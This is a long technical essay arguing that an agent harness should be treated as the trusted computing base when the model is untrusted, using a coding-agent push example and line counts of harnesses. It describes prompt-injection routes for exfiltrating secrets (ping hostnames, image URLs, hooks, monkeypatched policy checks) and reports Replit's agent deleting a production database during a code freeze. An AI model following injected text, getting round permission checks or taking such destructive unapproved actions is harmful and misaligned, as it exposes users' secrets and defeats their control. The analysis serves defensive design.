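# The agent harness as the trusted computing base when the model is untrusted

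## Trusted computing bases, agent harnesses and one agent turn step by step

An AI agent is a language model together with a harness, the software that reads the model's text and carries out the operations specified in it. On its own, the model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file, send an email or run a program. People use agents to write and test code, answer customers, search company records and operate web browsers.

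The division matters for security because nobody can yet guarantee what requests a model's text will contain. The model may make a mistake, follow instructions that a stranger planted in a web page, or pursue something its developers never intended. One response is to build the harness so that the system stays safe whatever text the model produces. In computer security, software that a system's safety depends on in this way is called the trusted computing base (TCB). The term and its associated standards come from American military computing of the 1970s and 1980s, when the untrusted party was a person at a terminal.

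### The trusted computing base

The US Department of Defense (1985) defined the trusted computing base (TCB) in its evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. A security policy is the set of rules about who may do what with which information. *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a summary of the changes from the 1983 edition, notes that the 1985 definition adds that a TCB consists of one or more components that together enforce a unified policy over a product or system. This addition suits agents, whose protection often comes from several programs by different developers.

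Under the definition, whether a TCB enforces its policy correctly depends solely on the mechanisms inside it and on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. In an agent, these parameters are mostly permission settings, so even a flawless checker gives little protection if they are set carelessly.

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines the TCB as the small part of the hardware and software on which security depends, as distinct from the much larger remainder, which can misbehave without affecting security. A designer who draws that boundary correctly can ignore every fault outside the TCB, at least as far as the security policy is concerned. The Department of Defense expressed the same hope in its 1985 preface, which says that in the strongest products most of the system's components "can be completely untrusted".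 The proposal for agents is to treat the model as one of those components.

Where the line falls depends on the policy. For a general-purpose computer, the Department of Defense expected the TCB to take in key parts of the operating system and perhaps all of it. It also allowed for systems whose policy concerns things that have meaning only to an application. There the application may enforce the policy, and the TCB then includes the relevant application code as well as the operating system code that supports it. An agent harness is a case of this kind. An operating system can stop a process from opening a file, but it has no notion of "the change that the developer asked for", and if the policy speaks of such things then some part of the harness has to enforce it. (The next section gives a test for deciding which parts.)

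A component is trusted if security depends on it, and trustworthy if there is good reason to think it will not fail. Components are often trusted without being trustworthy. For example, a hastily written permission check is trusted from the day a company deploys it, and may never become trustworthy. Likewise, calling a model untrusted is a design decision. It means that the policy should hold whatever the model's text contains, and a designer can adopt that rule even for a model that has never misbehaved.

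### The reference monitor and economy of mechanism

The standard for a trustworthy check is older than the Orange Book. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to let people with different security clearances share one computer, and it commissioned a panel to work out how. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write and run any program. Earlier defences had put a barrier around the machine and its users, which would not stop someone already inside it, so the defence had to be in whatever controlled the running of programs.

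Anderson called that control a reference monitor. Each time a program tries to use another program, some data or a device, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what the user behind the program may do. The list can take the form of a matrix, with a row for each party that acts, a column for each thing it might act on, and in each cell the permitted operations, such as read, write or execute. Any real mechanism that implements the idea has to meet three requirements:

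- It must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter the mechanism, its decisions are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If the designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

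Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. To read or write data on a device, however, a program had to call the operating system's supervisor, which mostly ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III itself was too large to serve as the monitor, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Anderson thought the successful break-ins by test teams were enough to show that the system did not resist tampering.

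Anderson described the supervisor, when it worked on behalf of a user's program, as in effect an extension of that user. A harness relates to a model in much the same way. It holds authority that the model lacks and uses that authority in response to requests in the model's text.

Anderson insisted on completeness because testing by a team of attackers can reveal flaws but cannot show their absence. If the team fails to break in, the state of the system is unknown, though the panel knew of no such team that had failed. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, traced the difficulty to the negative character of the requirement, which is to prevent *all* unauthorised actions. Ordinary use reveals a broken feature but not a hole in a protection mechanism, because ordinary users do not look for forbidden paths. Someone has to find the hole by reading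 the code.

Saltzer and Schroeder knew of no complete method for building large general-purpose systems without such flaws, so they offered eight design principles instead. The first is economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. They thought this applied to any part of a system, but especially to protection mechanisms.

A TCB doesn't have to be small, though a reference monitor does. The Department of Defense deliberately used "trusted computing base" to cover systems whose checking mechanism was too large or complex to meet Anderson's standard, including those where the TCB was the entire system. It warned that confidence becomes harder to reach as the amount of code in the TCB grows. It also thought that adding security to a finished system usually produces a TCB that covers most of the system, and it confined such systems to its lower grades.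 The 1985 edition also softened the wording for the higher grades, where developers' design documents now had to explain why the monitor was "tamper resistant" instead of "tamperproof", the word used in the 1983 edition.

### The parts of an agent

The model is the language model, which reads and produces text and has no direct effect on the world. The harness is the software that runs the model as an agent. It builds the prompt (the model's input text), reads the reply, carries out the requested actions and feeds back the results. Some developers write a harness from scratch, and others build one from a framework, a reusable library such as LangChain or AutoGen. The framework's code then runs inside the harness, along with the other packages it loads. A later section reports how much code this adds.

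A tool call is a structured request in the model's output for the harness to run a named operation with given arguments, for example "read file" with a file name. The list of available operations matters a great deal. Anderson's panel thought that a computer of its day could safely serve users who had only a query system, provided that the system checked every reference and that reliable, cleared people had built and maintained both it and the operating system under it. The panel thought no commercial system of the time was safe for users who could write programs. Agents differ in much the same way. A customer-service agent may have four narrow operations, such as looking up an order. A coding agent usually has a shell, the command interpreter through which a user can run any program on the machine, so a single "shell" tool in effect lets the model write and run programs.

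The harness implements some operations itself. Others come from a tool server, a separate program that offers operations to agents. Tool servers often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing and calling operations. A tool server may run on the user's machine or on a company's servers, and it often holds its own credentials.

Two kinds of software limit what a tool call can do. A policy engine is code that applies written rules to determine whether a requested action may proceed, before the action starts. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the code run for an agent can reach, whatever that code does once it is running.

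In a prompt injection, someone adds text to material the model reads, such as a web page, an email, a source code comment or a program's output, to change what the model requests. The attack works because the model receives both its instructions and this material as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection is the most familiar reason for treating a model as untrusted. It puts a stranger who has never used the machine in roughly the position of Anderson's malicious user.

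### One turn of a coding agent

An agent works in turns. In each turn, the harness sends the model a prompt, receives a reply, acts on it and prepares the next prompt. A modest task may take dozens of turns.

Suppose a developer maintains an open-source library and keeps a copy on her laptop. A user has reported a bug in issue 412 on the project's public page, where anyone with an account can write. She tells her coding agent to fix the bug and push (upload) the fix to the project's repository. The harness runs on her laptop as an ordinary program under her own user account. Her policy has two rules: the agent may push only to a new branch of this one repository, and no password or key may leave the laptop. A stranger has claimed in a comment below the bug report that the bug appears only when the test file contains the values from `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords.

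In the previous several turns, the harness fetched the issue, changed the code at the model's request and ran the tests. In the next turn, it pushes the fix.

1. Prompt assembly. The harness's main program, the orchestrating loop, joins together its standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, the project's settings, the developer's request and the record of earlier turns. That record includes the issue and the stranger's comment. Labels may mark which words came from whom, but nothing forces the model to respect them. The loop holds all the authority of the developer's account. It can read any file that she can, including the keys in her home directory, and it also holds the key that pays for the use of the model.

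2. The model's reply. A client library inside the harness sends the prompt to the model provider's servers, where the provider's software runs the model and returns its text. The model has no authority over the laptop. The client library has the harness's authority, and the provider receives whatever the prompt contains. If an earlier turn read `.env` into the record, the passwords leave the laptop here, before any check on a tool call. The reply in this turn contains a sentence of explanation and a request to run the shell command `git push origin fix-412`.

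3. Parsing. A parser finds the tool call in the reply and converts it into a data structure that holds the name of the operation, "shell", and its argument, the command. Part of this work may take place on the provider's servers and part in the harness. Parsing needs no access to files or to the network. But a parser that runs inside the harness process has the authority of that process anyway, and every later step works from the parser's output.

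4. Permission check. The policy engine compares the request with the rules in a settings file and allows it, refuses it or refers it to the developer. Her rules refer every push to her, so the harness displays the command and she approves it. The engine's authority is a veto, and anyone who can write to the settings file can change how it uses that veto. Notice also what the command leaves out. If the model followed the stranger's comment in an earlier turn, the passwords now sit in a test file inside the change, and the command looks exactly the same. The branch rule holds and the rule about passwords is about to fail.

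5. Execution. The harness starts a shell inside the sandbox, the shell starts the version-control program git, and git contacts the hosting site. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, which the harness has set. The authority at this step is whatever the sandbox leaves open plus any credential within reach. The tests could run with no network at all, whereas the push needs a connection and a key that can write to the repository. If the same key opens all of her repositories, then any program that runs at this step and can use the key can write to all of them. Other programs may well run: git starts a script called a pre-push hook if it finds one in the project's `.git` directory, and an earlier turn could have put one there unless the sandbox protects that directory. With a different design a tool server would do the push with its own credential. The key could then stay out of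 the sandbox, but the developer would depend on the tool server's code.

6. Returned result. The harness collects the output of the command and its exit code, which indicates success or failure, shortens the output if it is long and turns it into text for the model. The code that does this still runs with the developer's full authority, although it only needs to handle text. In this turn the output comes from git and the hosting site. In other turns it may be a web page or a file that a stranger wrote, and this is how the comment on issue 412 got into the record.

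7. Next prompt. The loop adds the result to the record, checks any limit on turns or spending, and goes back to Step 1. When a reply contains no tool call, the loop stops and shows the developer the answer. It has the same authority as in Step 1. Text that entered at Step 6 stays in the record, so an injected instruction can take effect many turns after the harness fetched it.

Only Step 4 looks like a reference monitor, and Anderson's requirements are hard to meet even there. For the check to be always invoked, every route from the parser to execution must go through the policy engine, including routes such as the pre-push hook, where one approved command starts another program. The check is tamper-proof only if nothing that runs at Step 5 can rewrite the policy engine or its settings file, both of which sit on the same laptop under the same user account. And if the policy engine shares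 a process with the loop, the client library and the parser, a reviewer must examine their code too, because a fault in any of them could alter or bypass the check.

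## What has to be trusted once the model is not

The case for building a safe agent around an untrusted model rests on four premises.

1. The model may produce any text at all.
2. The text has no effect on the world until some other component acts on it.
3. A security policy forbids certain effects, such as a push to the wrong repository. It makes no mention of what the model intended.
4. A component belongs to the TCB for a given policy if an arbitrary fault in it could break that policy while every other component works as designed. With an arbitrary fault, a component may do anything that its authority allows.

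If the other components, working as designed, uphold the policy for every text the model could produce, then the policy depends on those components alone and the model is outside the TCB. Otherwise, the model is inside the TCB, even if the designer calls it untrusted.

Several recent designs adopt premise 1 outright. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime designed on the assumption that a prompt injection has already succeeded and that the model does whatever the planted text says. In one example, a project file states that the agent may push to the main branch. The file might lead the model to request a push, but the push fails because the harness looks up the permission in a record that no text can expand. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), the coding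 agent's harness likewise checks each request against authority stored outside the conversation.

The membership test in premise 4 is wider than the Department of Defense's definition, which covered protection mechanisms. It also counts code such as the client library, which protects nothing but can break the policy if it shares a process with the policy engine. When two independent checks would each stop a forbidden action, the test has to count the pair as one component. Otherwise it would wrongly leave out both, because a fault in just one of them doesn't break the policy.

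### One agent under two policies

To apply the test to the running example, we need to state the developer's two rules for her agent more exactly. The push policy allows the agent to use her account at the hosting site only to push to this one repository. The secrecy policy forbids sending the contents of her private files, such as `.env`, to any other computer, including the model provider's.

On the laptop described earlier, a fault in any part of the harness process could cause it to push to any of her repositories or send any of her files anywhere. By this test, the whole harness and every package it loads are in the TCB for both policies.

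Suppose the developer rearranges the system. The harness and every command it runs are now inside a sandbox, with a copy of the project that includes `.env` because some tests need the passwords. The sandbox contains no key to the hosting site, and its network rules allow connections only to the model provider. A small tool server, the push server, holds the key and runs outside the sandbox under its own user account. When she approves a push, this server copies the new branch from the project folder into its own clean repository and pushes it to the address in its settings. No component examines the contents of the change.

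| Component | Push policy | Secrecy policy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Outside: whatever it requests, the push server has one destination | Inside: a request can copy `.env` into the prompt or into the change, and nothing else stops it |
| Harness process (loop, client library, parser, policy engine, result handling) | Outside: it has no key to the hosting site | Inside: it can read `.env` and send it to the provider |
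| Commands run for the agent, such as the tests | Outside: they have no key either | Inside: they can write the passwords into a file in the change |
| Push server and its copy of git | Inside: it holds the key and chooses the destination | Inside: it can read the project folder and send data out |
| Operating system, sandbox and terminal | Inside: a fault could expose the key or her logged-in browser | Inside: a fault could open another way out |
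| Hosting site | Inside: it decides which repository a push changes | Outside: a private file that reaches it has already left |
| Model provider's servers | Outside: they can only return text | Outside: a private file that reaches them has already left |
| Developer's settings and approvals | Inside: she names the permitted repository | Inside: she decides which files the sandbox contains |

The same agent on the same laptop therefore has two different TCBs. She does not have to trust the model or any of the harness for the push policy. She has to trust both for the secrecy policy, which is likely to fail because a stranger can influence the model through a comment on issue 412. Her approval of the push command is again little help, because an agent that can read a key can copy it into a file that it is allowed to push, as Eisenach and colleagues note of their own runtime.

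Small details can change which components have to be trusted. If the push server ran git directly in the project folder, a pre-push hook written there at the model's request would run with access to the key. The TCB for the push policy would then also include the model, the harness process and the test commands.

The developer could shrink the TCB for the secrecy policy by putting made-up passwords in the sandbox's copy of `.env`. Nothing in the sandbox could then read a private file, so the model, the harness process and the commands would drop out of the TCB, but some of her tests would stop working. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder case, a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload a finished software package. The developer wants the agent to use the key only for the upload, but an access rule can only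 grant or refuse the key. The standard way to restrict how data is used is information-flow control, which attaches a label to each piece of data and follows the label through the program. Nobody knows how to follow labels through a language model, though, so a designer has to assume that every output carries the labels of every input, and soon everything counts as secret.

A secrecy policy also has more ways to fail, because it forbids an outcome rather than a particular action. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a coding agent that could run `ping` without approval. An injected instruction made it put secrets from `.env` into the hostname, and the DNS lookup delivered them to the attacker. In another of their cases, a chat application leaked conversations through the URL of an invisible image. In a third, control codes in a model's output made the user's terminal send network requests.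 The designer of a secrecy policy has to find all such routes, including those in programs that only display text.

Hiding credentials from the agent's tools is a basic step towards secrecy, and it is easy to get wrong. Joshi scored a self-built harness against a 30-item checklist and found that 11 items held, 14 did not and 5 remained untested. The harness failed the item requiring credential stores to be hidden from every tool. This is one builder's assessment of one harness, with no second rater, so it is little evidence of how common the fault is.

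### Where the model belongs

Christodorescu and colleagues hold that the TCB of an agent system is built on language models and is therefore probabilistic. They compare it to a processor that blocks the execution of data as code only some of the time. A reference monitor that refuses 99% of forbidden requests is no better, since an attacker can search for the remaining 1%. They also define a TCB as something an attacker cannot influence, and an attacker can influence a model that reads strangers' web pages. Their statement is therefore best read as a description of products on sale. In one of their cases, a hidden instruction in a message led Microsoft 365 Copilot to look for sensitive data and encode it in a link, which sent the data out when the user clicked it. The policy was that a user's email stays private, and only the model's judgement and the user's caution protected it, so the model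 was in the TCB by the membership test.

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) appear to treat the model as both untrusted and trusted. They call it an "untrusted code generator" and tell operators to assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Yet their list of TCB components begins with the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Including these is a mistake for the push policy, because someone who tampers with the weights can at worst make the model produce any text, and premise 1 already allows for that. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun also aim to protect the integrity of the agent's behaviour and to prevent disallowed content. No check on tool calls can guarantee either, so the weights and the system prompt do belong in the TCB under a policy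 that includes those goals.

Designs that exclude the model from the trusted computing base have narrower policies. *Right to History* (2026) trusts only a small kernel and promises a faithful record of the agent's actions, which doesn't depend on the model behaving well. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) addresses forbidden tool calls and data flows, and requires that no trusted component use a language model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) treats the cloud model that runs the agent as possibly hostile, but trusts an optional local model that processes classified files.

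Most of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in policy and in the systems under discussion. Excluding models from the TCB is harder to justify when a model helps make the security decision. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) places language models and classifiers outside the TCB, but allows some policy decisions, such as whether a document is sensitive, to depend on a classifier. Suppose the rule is that no sensitive document may leave the company. If the classifier labels every document as harmless, the enforcement code will let them all out even when it works correctly. The classifier is therefore inside the TCB for that rule. *AgentKernel* (2026) counts two classifiers based on language models as part of its own TCB because their verdicts affect what reaches the agent and what the agent may do. Its designers would like to show that the fixed checks are enough by themselves,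 which would remove the classifiers from the TCB.

There is also disagreement about who writes the rules, which the choice of policy does not settle. Christodorescu and colleagues consider an agent told to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The right permissions cover one page and one comment box, but they change if the user then asks for a summary of the issue. No programmer wrote these permissions in advance, so either the user has to write them or software has to infer them from the request. If a language model infers them, a fault in that model could grant the agent far too much access, so the TCB includes a model again. The developer in the running example can write "push only to this repository" once and use it for a year, but she can't do that with "change only the code that issue 412 is about". Excluding the model from the TCB works for fixed rules like the first, but nobody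 has shown that it can be done for rules that depend on the meaning of each task. Christodorescu and colleagues suspect that provable security on top of a probabilistic component may be impossible.

### Dependencies on the rest of the harness

A designer who doesn't trust the model may also want to avoid trusting most of the harness, and rely only on a small checker attached to it. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built such a checker, a gate that examines tool calls before they run. Adapters connect it to three existing harnesses without changing their code. Without using a language model, the gate checks whether someone with authority permitted the action and, separately, whether the data in the request may be sent to the requested destination.

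Their account of the TCB includes an objection to their own kind of design: "Excluding the rest of the harness from the TCB does not remove these dependencies." The gate relies on three services from the host harness:

- The harness must hand every tool call to the gate before running it. If one route skips the gate, as the pre-push hook could on the developer's laptop, the gate has nothing to refuse.
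- When the harness reports that the user approved a request, the user must really have done so. In some cases the gate infers an approval because a call that needed one went ahead successfully, and the inference is sound only if the harness enforces its own approval step.
- Access controls must stop the agent from changing the gate's rules and stored state.

The code that provides these services belongs to the trusted computing base, as does any other code in the same process that could interfere with it, even if the designer draws a smaller boundary on a diagram. The designer can still truthfully claim that the gate contains the decision logic, which makes that logic easier to review.

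The three harnesses also differ in whether they let the gate veto a call. DeepSeek Harness does. In OpenCode, the hook that Zhang and colleagues evaluated could only record findings, so a forbidden call could still run after the gate identified it. OpenClaw can support a veto, but only with a tighter integration than the one used for their earlier measurements, which recorded events without blocking them. The same decision code can therefore work as a reference monitor in one harness and only as a log in another, and a reviewer can't tell which from that code alone.

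One way to remove the harness from the trusted computing base is to take away its authority, as the developer did when she moved the key to the push server. NVIDIA describes a broader version in its account of OpenShell, a runtime that starts the whole harness, including its plugins and tool servers, inside a boundary that the runtime enforces. The runtime and the operating system must then be trusted instead. This boundary works well for rules about files, processes and network addresses, but less well for rules that depend on what the user asked for, because that information is inside the harness.

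### Wrong answers and permitted harm

Even a perfect TCB would leave two kinds of failure untouched, and the first is a wrong answer. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers. An author adds a sentence claiming that leading experts consider the paper the best in its field, and the agent writes a kinder review. The sentence contains no instruction, and the agent makes no forbidden tool call. Qu and colleagues call the missing property Judgment Integrity. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the material the agent must read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) its decision. Let δ be an addition to the material that would not change the conclusion of a correct reader. The property requires, for every such δ, that

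*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*).

Only the model computes *J*, so for this policy the model is in the TCB by definition. Qu and colleagues point out that defences which constrain tool calls give no protection here, even strong ones such as CaMeL, which derives the agent's sequence of actions from the user's request alone. Their equation also does not guarantee correct scores, because an agent that gives every paper the same score satisfies it.

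A wrong answer from a coding agent can do lasting damage. Suppose the stranger on issue 412 had ignored the passwords and argued that an input check in the library was too strict, and this led the model to remove the check. The agent pushes the change to the permitted repository and no private file leaves the laptop, so both of the developer's policies hold, but everyone who installs the next version of the library gets a security hole. Only someone who reads the change, or a test that covers the missing check, would catch it.

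The other kind of failure is a harmful action that the rules permit. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's long-term memory, comes with proofs that hold even if its models behave adversarially, but its threat model excludes misdirection among values that the user has typed or endorsed. For example, if a user has approved two bank accounts, *PerMIT* treats a payment to the wrong one as a failure of usefulness rather than a breach of security.

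Such harm can occur without an attacker. *The Untrusted Tenant*, a newsletter article on securing agents, describes how the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent had the access it needed without any injection or exploit. A rule blocking writes to the production database during the freeze would have prevented the loss, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026), whose harness acts as a reference monitor, explicitly leaves decisions about which effects to authorise to business and policy judgement outside the system.

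## How much code: lines and dependencies in harnesses and frameworks

When a harness runs as an ordinary program on the developer's laptop, the TCB for both of her policies includes the whole harness and every package it loads. A reviewer would have to read all of that code. In the coding agents that researchers measured in 2026, the harness alone has between about 5,000 and more than a million lines.

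### Eleven harnesses by size

In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of eleven harnesses. Ten can write code themselves. The other, OpenClaw, is a personal assistant used through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and it passes coding work to other agents. The researchers counted the lines in the main source tree of one version of each system, in most cases a July 2026 release. For most systems they give only a size band, and they warn that the numbers are approximate and can't be reproduced with a different counting convention. One tool may include comments, blank lines or tests that another skips. They used Claude Code, one of the eleven harnesses, to help with the analysis.

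The table includes seL4, a small operating-system kernel, for scale. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) gives a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code meets its specification. Very few programs of any size have such a proof.

| System | Version and date | Lines of code | Type of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 2.4.5, July 2026 | about 5,000, with a core of about 100 | Approximate, main source tree |
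| seL4 | 2009 | 8,700 of C and 600 of assembler | Rounded count of the kernel |
| Aider | 0.86.3.dev, May 2026 | 20,000–40,000 | Band, main source tree |
| Mistral Vibe | 2.19.1, July 2026 | 20,000–40,000 | Band, main source tree |
| OpenHands | SDK 1.34.0, July 2026 | 80,000–110,000 | Band, main source tree |
| Pi | 0.80.6, July 2026 | 80,000–110,000 | Band, main source tree |
| OpenCode | 1.17.18, July 2026 | 500,000 or more | Band, main source tree |
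| OpenClaw | 2026.6.11, July 2026 | 500,000 or more | Band, main source tree |
| Claude Code | Source copy of March 2026 | 500,000 or more | Band, main source tree |
| Gemini CLI | 0.50.0, July 2026 | 600,000 or more | Band, main source tree |
| Hermes | 0.18.2, July 2026 | 600,000 or more | Band, main source tree |
| Codex | 0.144.1, July 2026 | about 1.1 million | Approximate, main source tree |

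Only mini-SWE-agent is smaller than seL4, and Codex is more than a hundred times larger. Six of the eleven have at least half a million lines. Anderson's panel thought GCOS III, at 200,000 to 300,000 machine instructions, was far too large to analyse completely. One line of source code usually becomes several instructions.

People often describe mini-SWE-agent as a 100-line agent, which is true only of its core. The rest of the 5,000 lines is the package around that core. The small size also reflects how little the program checks. It offers the model a single tool, a shell, and its built-in safety controls amount to limits on cost and on the number of steps. It has no rules about which commands may run, so any policy about files or repositories has to come from the environment around it. (Its benchmark results, which are close to those of much larger systems, come up in a later section.)

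Even this program is growing. Its 2.4 versions added a time limit and a rule that stops the loop after several badly formed replies in a row.

### Checking the figure for Claude Code

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, with a debugging file that pointed to an archive of the full source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) put the size at nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines, and Nolan (2026), in *Fortune*, gave roughly 1,900 files. Axios also reports that a company spokesperson confirmed the release included internal source code and blamed a packaging error, but Anthropic's statement contained no count.

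Olson (2026), in *The Claude Code leak in four charts*, downloaded a copy of the leaked code and counted 512,664 lines of TypeScript in 1,884 files. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a scholarly study of the same version, gives roughly 512,000 lines in about 1,884 files. The reported figure therefore holds for version 2.1.88.

Other published counts differ widely. *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), a compilation of community analyses, gives about 163,318 lines for the same version, and bits-bytes-nn's *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) gives more than 4,600 files. The writers may have counted different things. Olson's count is the best supported, because he specifies the version and file types and his totals match those of Liu and colleagues.

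The source can also differ in size from the program on a user's machine. Claude Code's developers can leave features out when they build a release, and Liu and colleagues note that different builds may be functionally different applications. Olson found code for a collectible-pet game that he thought might never ship. That code poses no risk if the build leaves it out, but a strict reviewer has to read it if the game ships and runs in the same process as the permission checks.

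Outsiders normally could not measure any of this. Rombaut excluded Claude Code from *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a source-code study of thirteen open-source coding agents, because Anthropic had published only a compiled program. Barbaste and colleagues had to use the March copy, although their study otherwise describes July releases and Claude Code had reached version 2.1.206 by July.

### What the lines do

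A reviewer would like to know how much of the code calls the model, how much checks permissions and how much does neither. The most quoted answer is a community estimate that 1.6% of Claude Code is "AI decision logic" and the other 98.4% is the code around it. Liu and colleagues quoted this estimate without counting the lines themselves, but *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) presents it as their finding. On 512,000 lines, 1.6% would be about 8,200, which is plausible, but it is unclear what counts as decision logic.

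The size of the central loop gives a firmer comparison. Claude Code's loop is in `query.ts`, which has 1,729 lines according to bits-bytes-nn, or about 0.3% of Olson's total. The file also contains steps that shorten the conversation before each call to the model. Barbaste and colleagues put Pi's loop at about 790 lines, at most 1% of the program. In mini-SWE-agent the core is about 2%. The loop that people usually draw in diagrams of an agent is therefore a small part of the code they would need to review.

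The code that talks to model providers is larger than these loops suggest. Providers expect requests in different formats and differ in details such as how they store repeated prompts. Pi's developers wrote nine versions of this code by hand to cover 35 built-in providers. OpenCode has about 1,400 lines just for adjusting requests to particular vendors. mini-SWE-agent avoids nearly all of this by making one call to LiteLLM, a package with one interface to more than a hundred models. OpenHands and Aider also use LiteLLM. LiteLLM's code then handles the differences between providers, but it isn't included in the harness's line count.

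There is no published figure for the share of code that handles permission checks. Liu and colleagues found the relevant code in several places in Claude Code, including a folder of rule checks inside `utils/`, a separate permission handler and two files of type definitions. bits-bytes-nn's comparison lists the main rule file, `permissions.ts`, as "52K", presumably kilobytes. If its lines are as long on average as those in `query.ts`, which Liu and colleagues give as 68 kilobytes, the rule file would have about 1,300 lines. That is a rough estimate for one file, and much of the code that can change a permission decision is outside it.

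Liu and colleagues describe seven independent safety layers, each of which can block a request. The layers include rules under which a refusal always overrides a permission, a machine-learning classifier that judges requests in one mode, and a sandbox for shell commands. There are also hooks, small programs that run at set points, some of which can change permission decisions.

An ordinary mistake in one rule leaves the other layers in force. The layers are much less independent under the membership test from the previous section, which allows an arbitrary fault, because most of the checking code runs inside the harness's own process. Even the code that decides whether to sandbox a given shell command is in the harness, in `shouldUseSandbox.ts`. A fault that took over the process could skip most of the layers at once. The relevant line count under this test therefore includes all the code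 in the process, of which the roughly 1,300 lines of rules are a small part.

What is in the rest? Olson's directory counts give a partial answer for Claude Code:

- `utils/`, a mixed collection of supporting code that also holds the permission rules, has about 180,000 lines, or 35% of the total.
- `tools/` has about 50,800 lines, or 10%. This is the code that reads and writes files, runs shell commands and fetches web pages for the agent.
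- `hooks/`, `bridge/` and `cli/` together have about 44,000 lines, or 9%, and connect the program to code editors and to the command line.

Much of the remainder is code for the terminal display, connections to other services and the commands that users type. Other large harnesses are similar. Barbaste and colleagues found that about three-fifths of OpenCode's source, excluding tests, is for its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and a library for other programs. Codex has more than 100,000 lines for features such as plugins, a voice interface and connections to other applications. Most of the code in a large harness is there to make the product convenient, and whether it is in the TCB depends on which process it runs in.

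### Direct, indirect and optional dependencies

A harness's own code is only part of what it loads. Its dependency footprint is the set of third-party packages that end up in the running program, and they get there in different ways.

A direct dependency is a package that the harness's developers chose and listed, such as LiteLLM in mini-SWE-agent. An indirect dependency is a package that another dependency needs. An optional dependency is installed only if the person installing the software asks for an extra feature.

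Each package that LiteLLM depends on can bring in others. For example, one of the packages it lists is httpx, which sends web requests. Version 0.28.1 of httpx needs anyio, certifi, httpcore and idna, and httpcore also needs h11. Listing httpx therefore brings in at least six packages, including httpx itself. The exact total depends on the versions of anyio and Python. Optional support for HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's main protocol, adds h2 and the two packages it needs, hpack and hyperframe, for a total of at least nine.

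h11 reads data from the network and runs with the same authority as mini-SWE-agent's own code, though the agent's developers did not choose it and may never have looked at it.

A framework such as LangChain, AutoGen or CrewAI adds its own dependencies to the footprint. But Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses they studied imports a general-purpose agent framework. Even Gemini CLI uses neither of Google's own. The developers wrote their own loops, so LangChain's code is not part of the TCB of Claude Code or Codex. These harnesses are mostly well-known coding agents, several from large companies, and a small firm building a customer-service agent may well use a framework. The framework would then be part of that agent's TCB, so the rate of bugs in frameworks, covered in the next section, matters in practice.

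The list of packages can also change after installation. OpenCode can install support for a new model provider while it is running, based on an entry in an online registry. Codex can load plugins from a marketplace. A reviewer who examined every package at installation would miss anything added later.

### How one package gets all of the harness's authority

A package for sending web requests can read the developer's passwords because of how Python and Node, the programs that run most Python and JavaScript agents, load other people's code.

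When the harness imports a package, Python or Node runs the package's start-up code before the harness calls any of its functions. That code runs in the harness's process, under the developer's user account. The operating system attaches permissions to the process and doesn't track which package an instruction came from, so if the harness can read `.env` and open network connections, every package it loads can too. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) calls authority that a program inherits this way "ambient".

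Code in the same process also shares the harness's memory. In Python, a package can replace another package's function with a single assignment. If the policy engine has a function that returns "allow" or "refuse", any package in the process could replace it with one that always returns "allow", without changing the file on disk that a reviewer had approved. Node allows much the same for many shared functions. Node can restrict a process's access to files when it starts, but the restriction applies to the whole process, so a harness that needs a file cannot withhold it from one of its packages.

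In March 2026 attackers exploited this arrangement through LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious versions of the package, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, on 24 March, the first at 10:39 UTC. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) identified the same versions and attributed the attack to a group known as TeamPCP.

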